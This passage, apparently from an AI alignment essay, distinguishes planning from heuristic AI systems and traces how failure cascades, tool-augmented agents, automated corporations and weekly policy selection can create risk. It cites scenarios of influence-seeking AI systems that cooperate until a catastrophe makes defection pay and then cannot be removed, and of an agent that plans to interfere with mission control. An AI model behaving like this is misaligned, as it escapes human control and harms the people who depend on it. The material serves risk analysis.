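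Shah and colleagues took the idea from Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano expected an unrecoverable cascade to begin during a period of vulnerability, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. But his systems seek influence, so they cooperate while it benefits them and stop when they would gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe. This requires foresight, or something very like it. He thinks the main difference from an ordinary accident is that powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably can't get rid of them. After a cascade among heuristic policies, nothing would be working against the repairs. This is a good reason to think that planners pose the greater risk of permanent catastrophe, even if both kinds of cascade look the same at first.

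### Giving a heuristic policy a planner

A heuristic policy can't plan a way around unfamiliar obstacles, but it may be able to call a tool that can. Suppose boulders surround the lander's red crater, and engineers connect the lander to a route planner. The old rule still picks out red ground, but now it passes the location to the planner, which finds a path between the boulders and into the crater.

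By the criterion used here, the combined system plans its route but not its destination. The craft changes its route if a boulder moves, but it still goes to the crater if the crater fills with soft dust that doesn't affect the route. The system can therefore get past obstacles like a planner while ignoring evidence that the destination is a bad one.

The danger depends on the tool. A route planner searches only over routes, so it will never produce a plan to interfere with mission control. A general-purpose agent told to reach the red ground by any means might produce one. In that case most of the danger comes from the agent, as Hubinger would expect. The heuristic policy still matters because it set the agent's goal, and an inspector who examined only the agent would find nothing wrong with its planning.

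### When is the whole system a planner?

A group of systems can also plan when none of its members does. *Alignment report reviewer questions* suggests that it may be fair to describe a fully automated corporation as planning, even if none of the AI systems in it has much ability to plan. For instance, one system might list possible products, a second might predict the sales of any product it receives, and a third might order production of the product with the highest number. Together, the systems represent the consequences of several actions and choose an action by comparing those consequences, which meets the criterion for planning.

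A designer who keeps selecting the best-scoring variant is harder to classify. Suppose a video site tests 100 versions of its recommendation policy each week, keeps the one that gets the most clicks, and makes 100 slightly altered copies of it for the following week. If the site tests them on real viewers, this is selection without planning, like natural selection, because nobody predicts the results before they happen. If it tests them in a simulator and releases only the winner, the site is planning, and the choice of policy is its action, even though the released policy could be exactly the same in both cases.

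This distinction may matter less to the viewers than the fact that selection continues. A frozen policy may stop raising its proxy before it does much harm, but the weekly contest can keep increasing clicks even if this harms things the score leaves out. Christiano similarly argues that his concern is the same whether the trial and error is done by gradient descent or by engineers adjusting an automated company.

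An engineer who inspected this week's policy might find only harmless-looking preferences for certain videos. The pressure towards more clicks comes from how the site replaces its policies, so freezing or retraining one version would not remove it. The site would have to change the score it uses to compare policies or stop making them compete.
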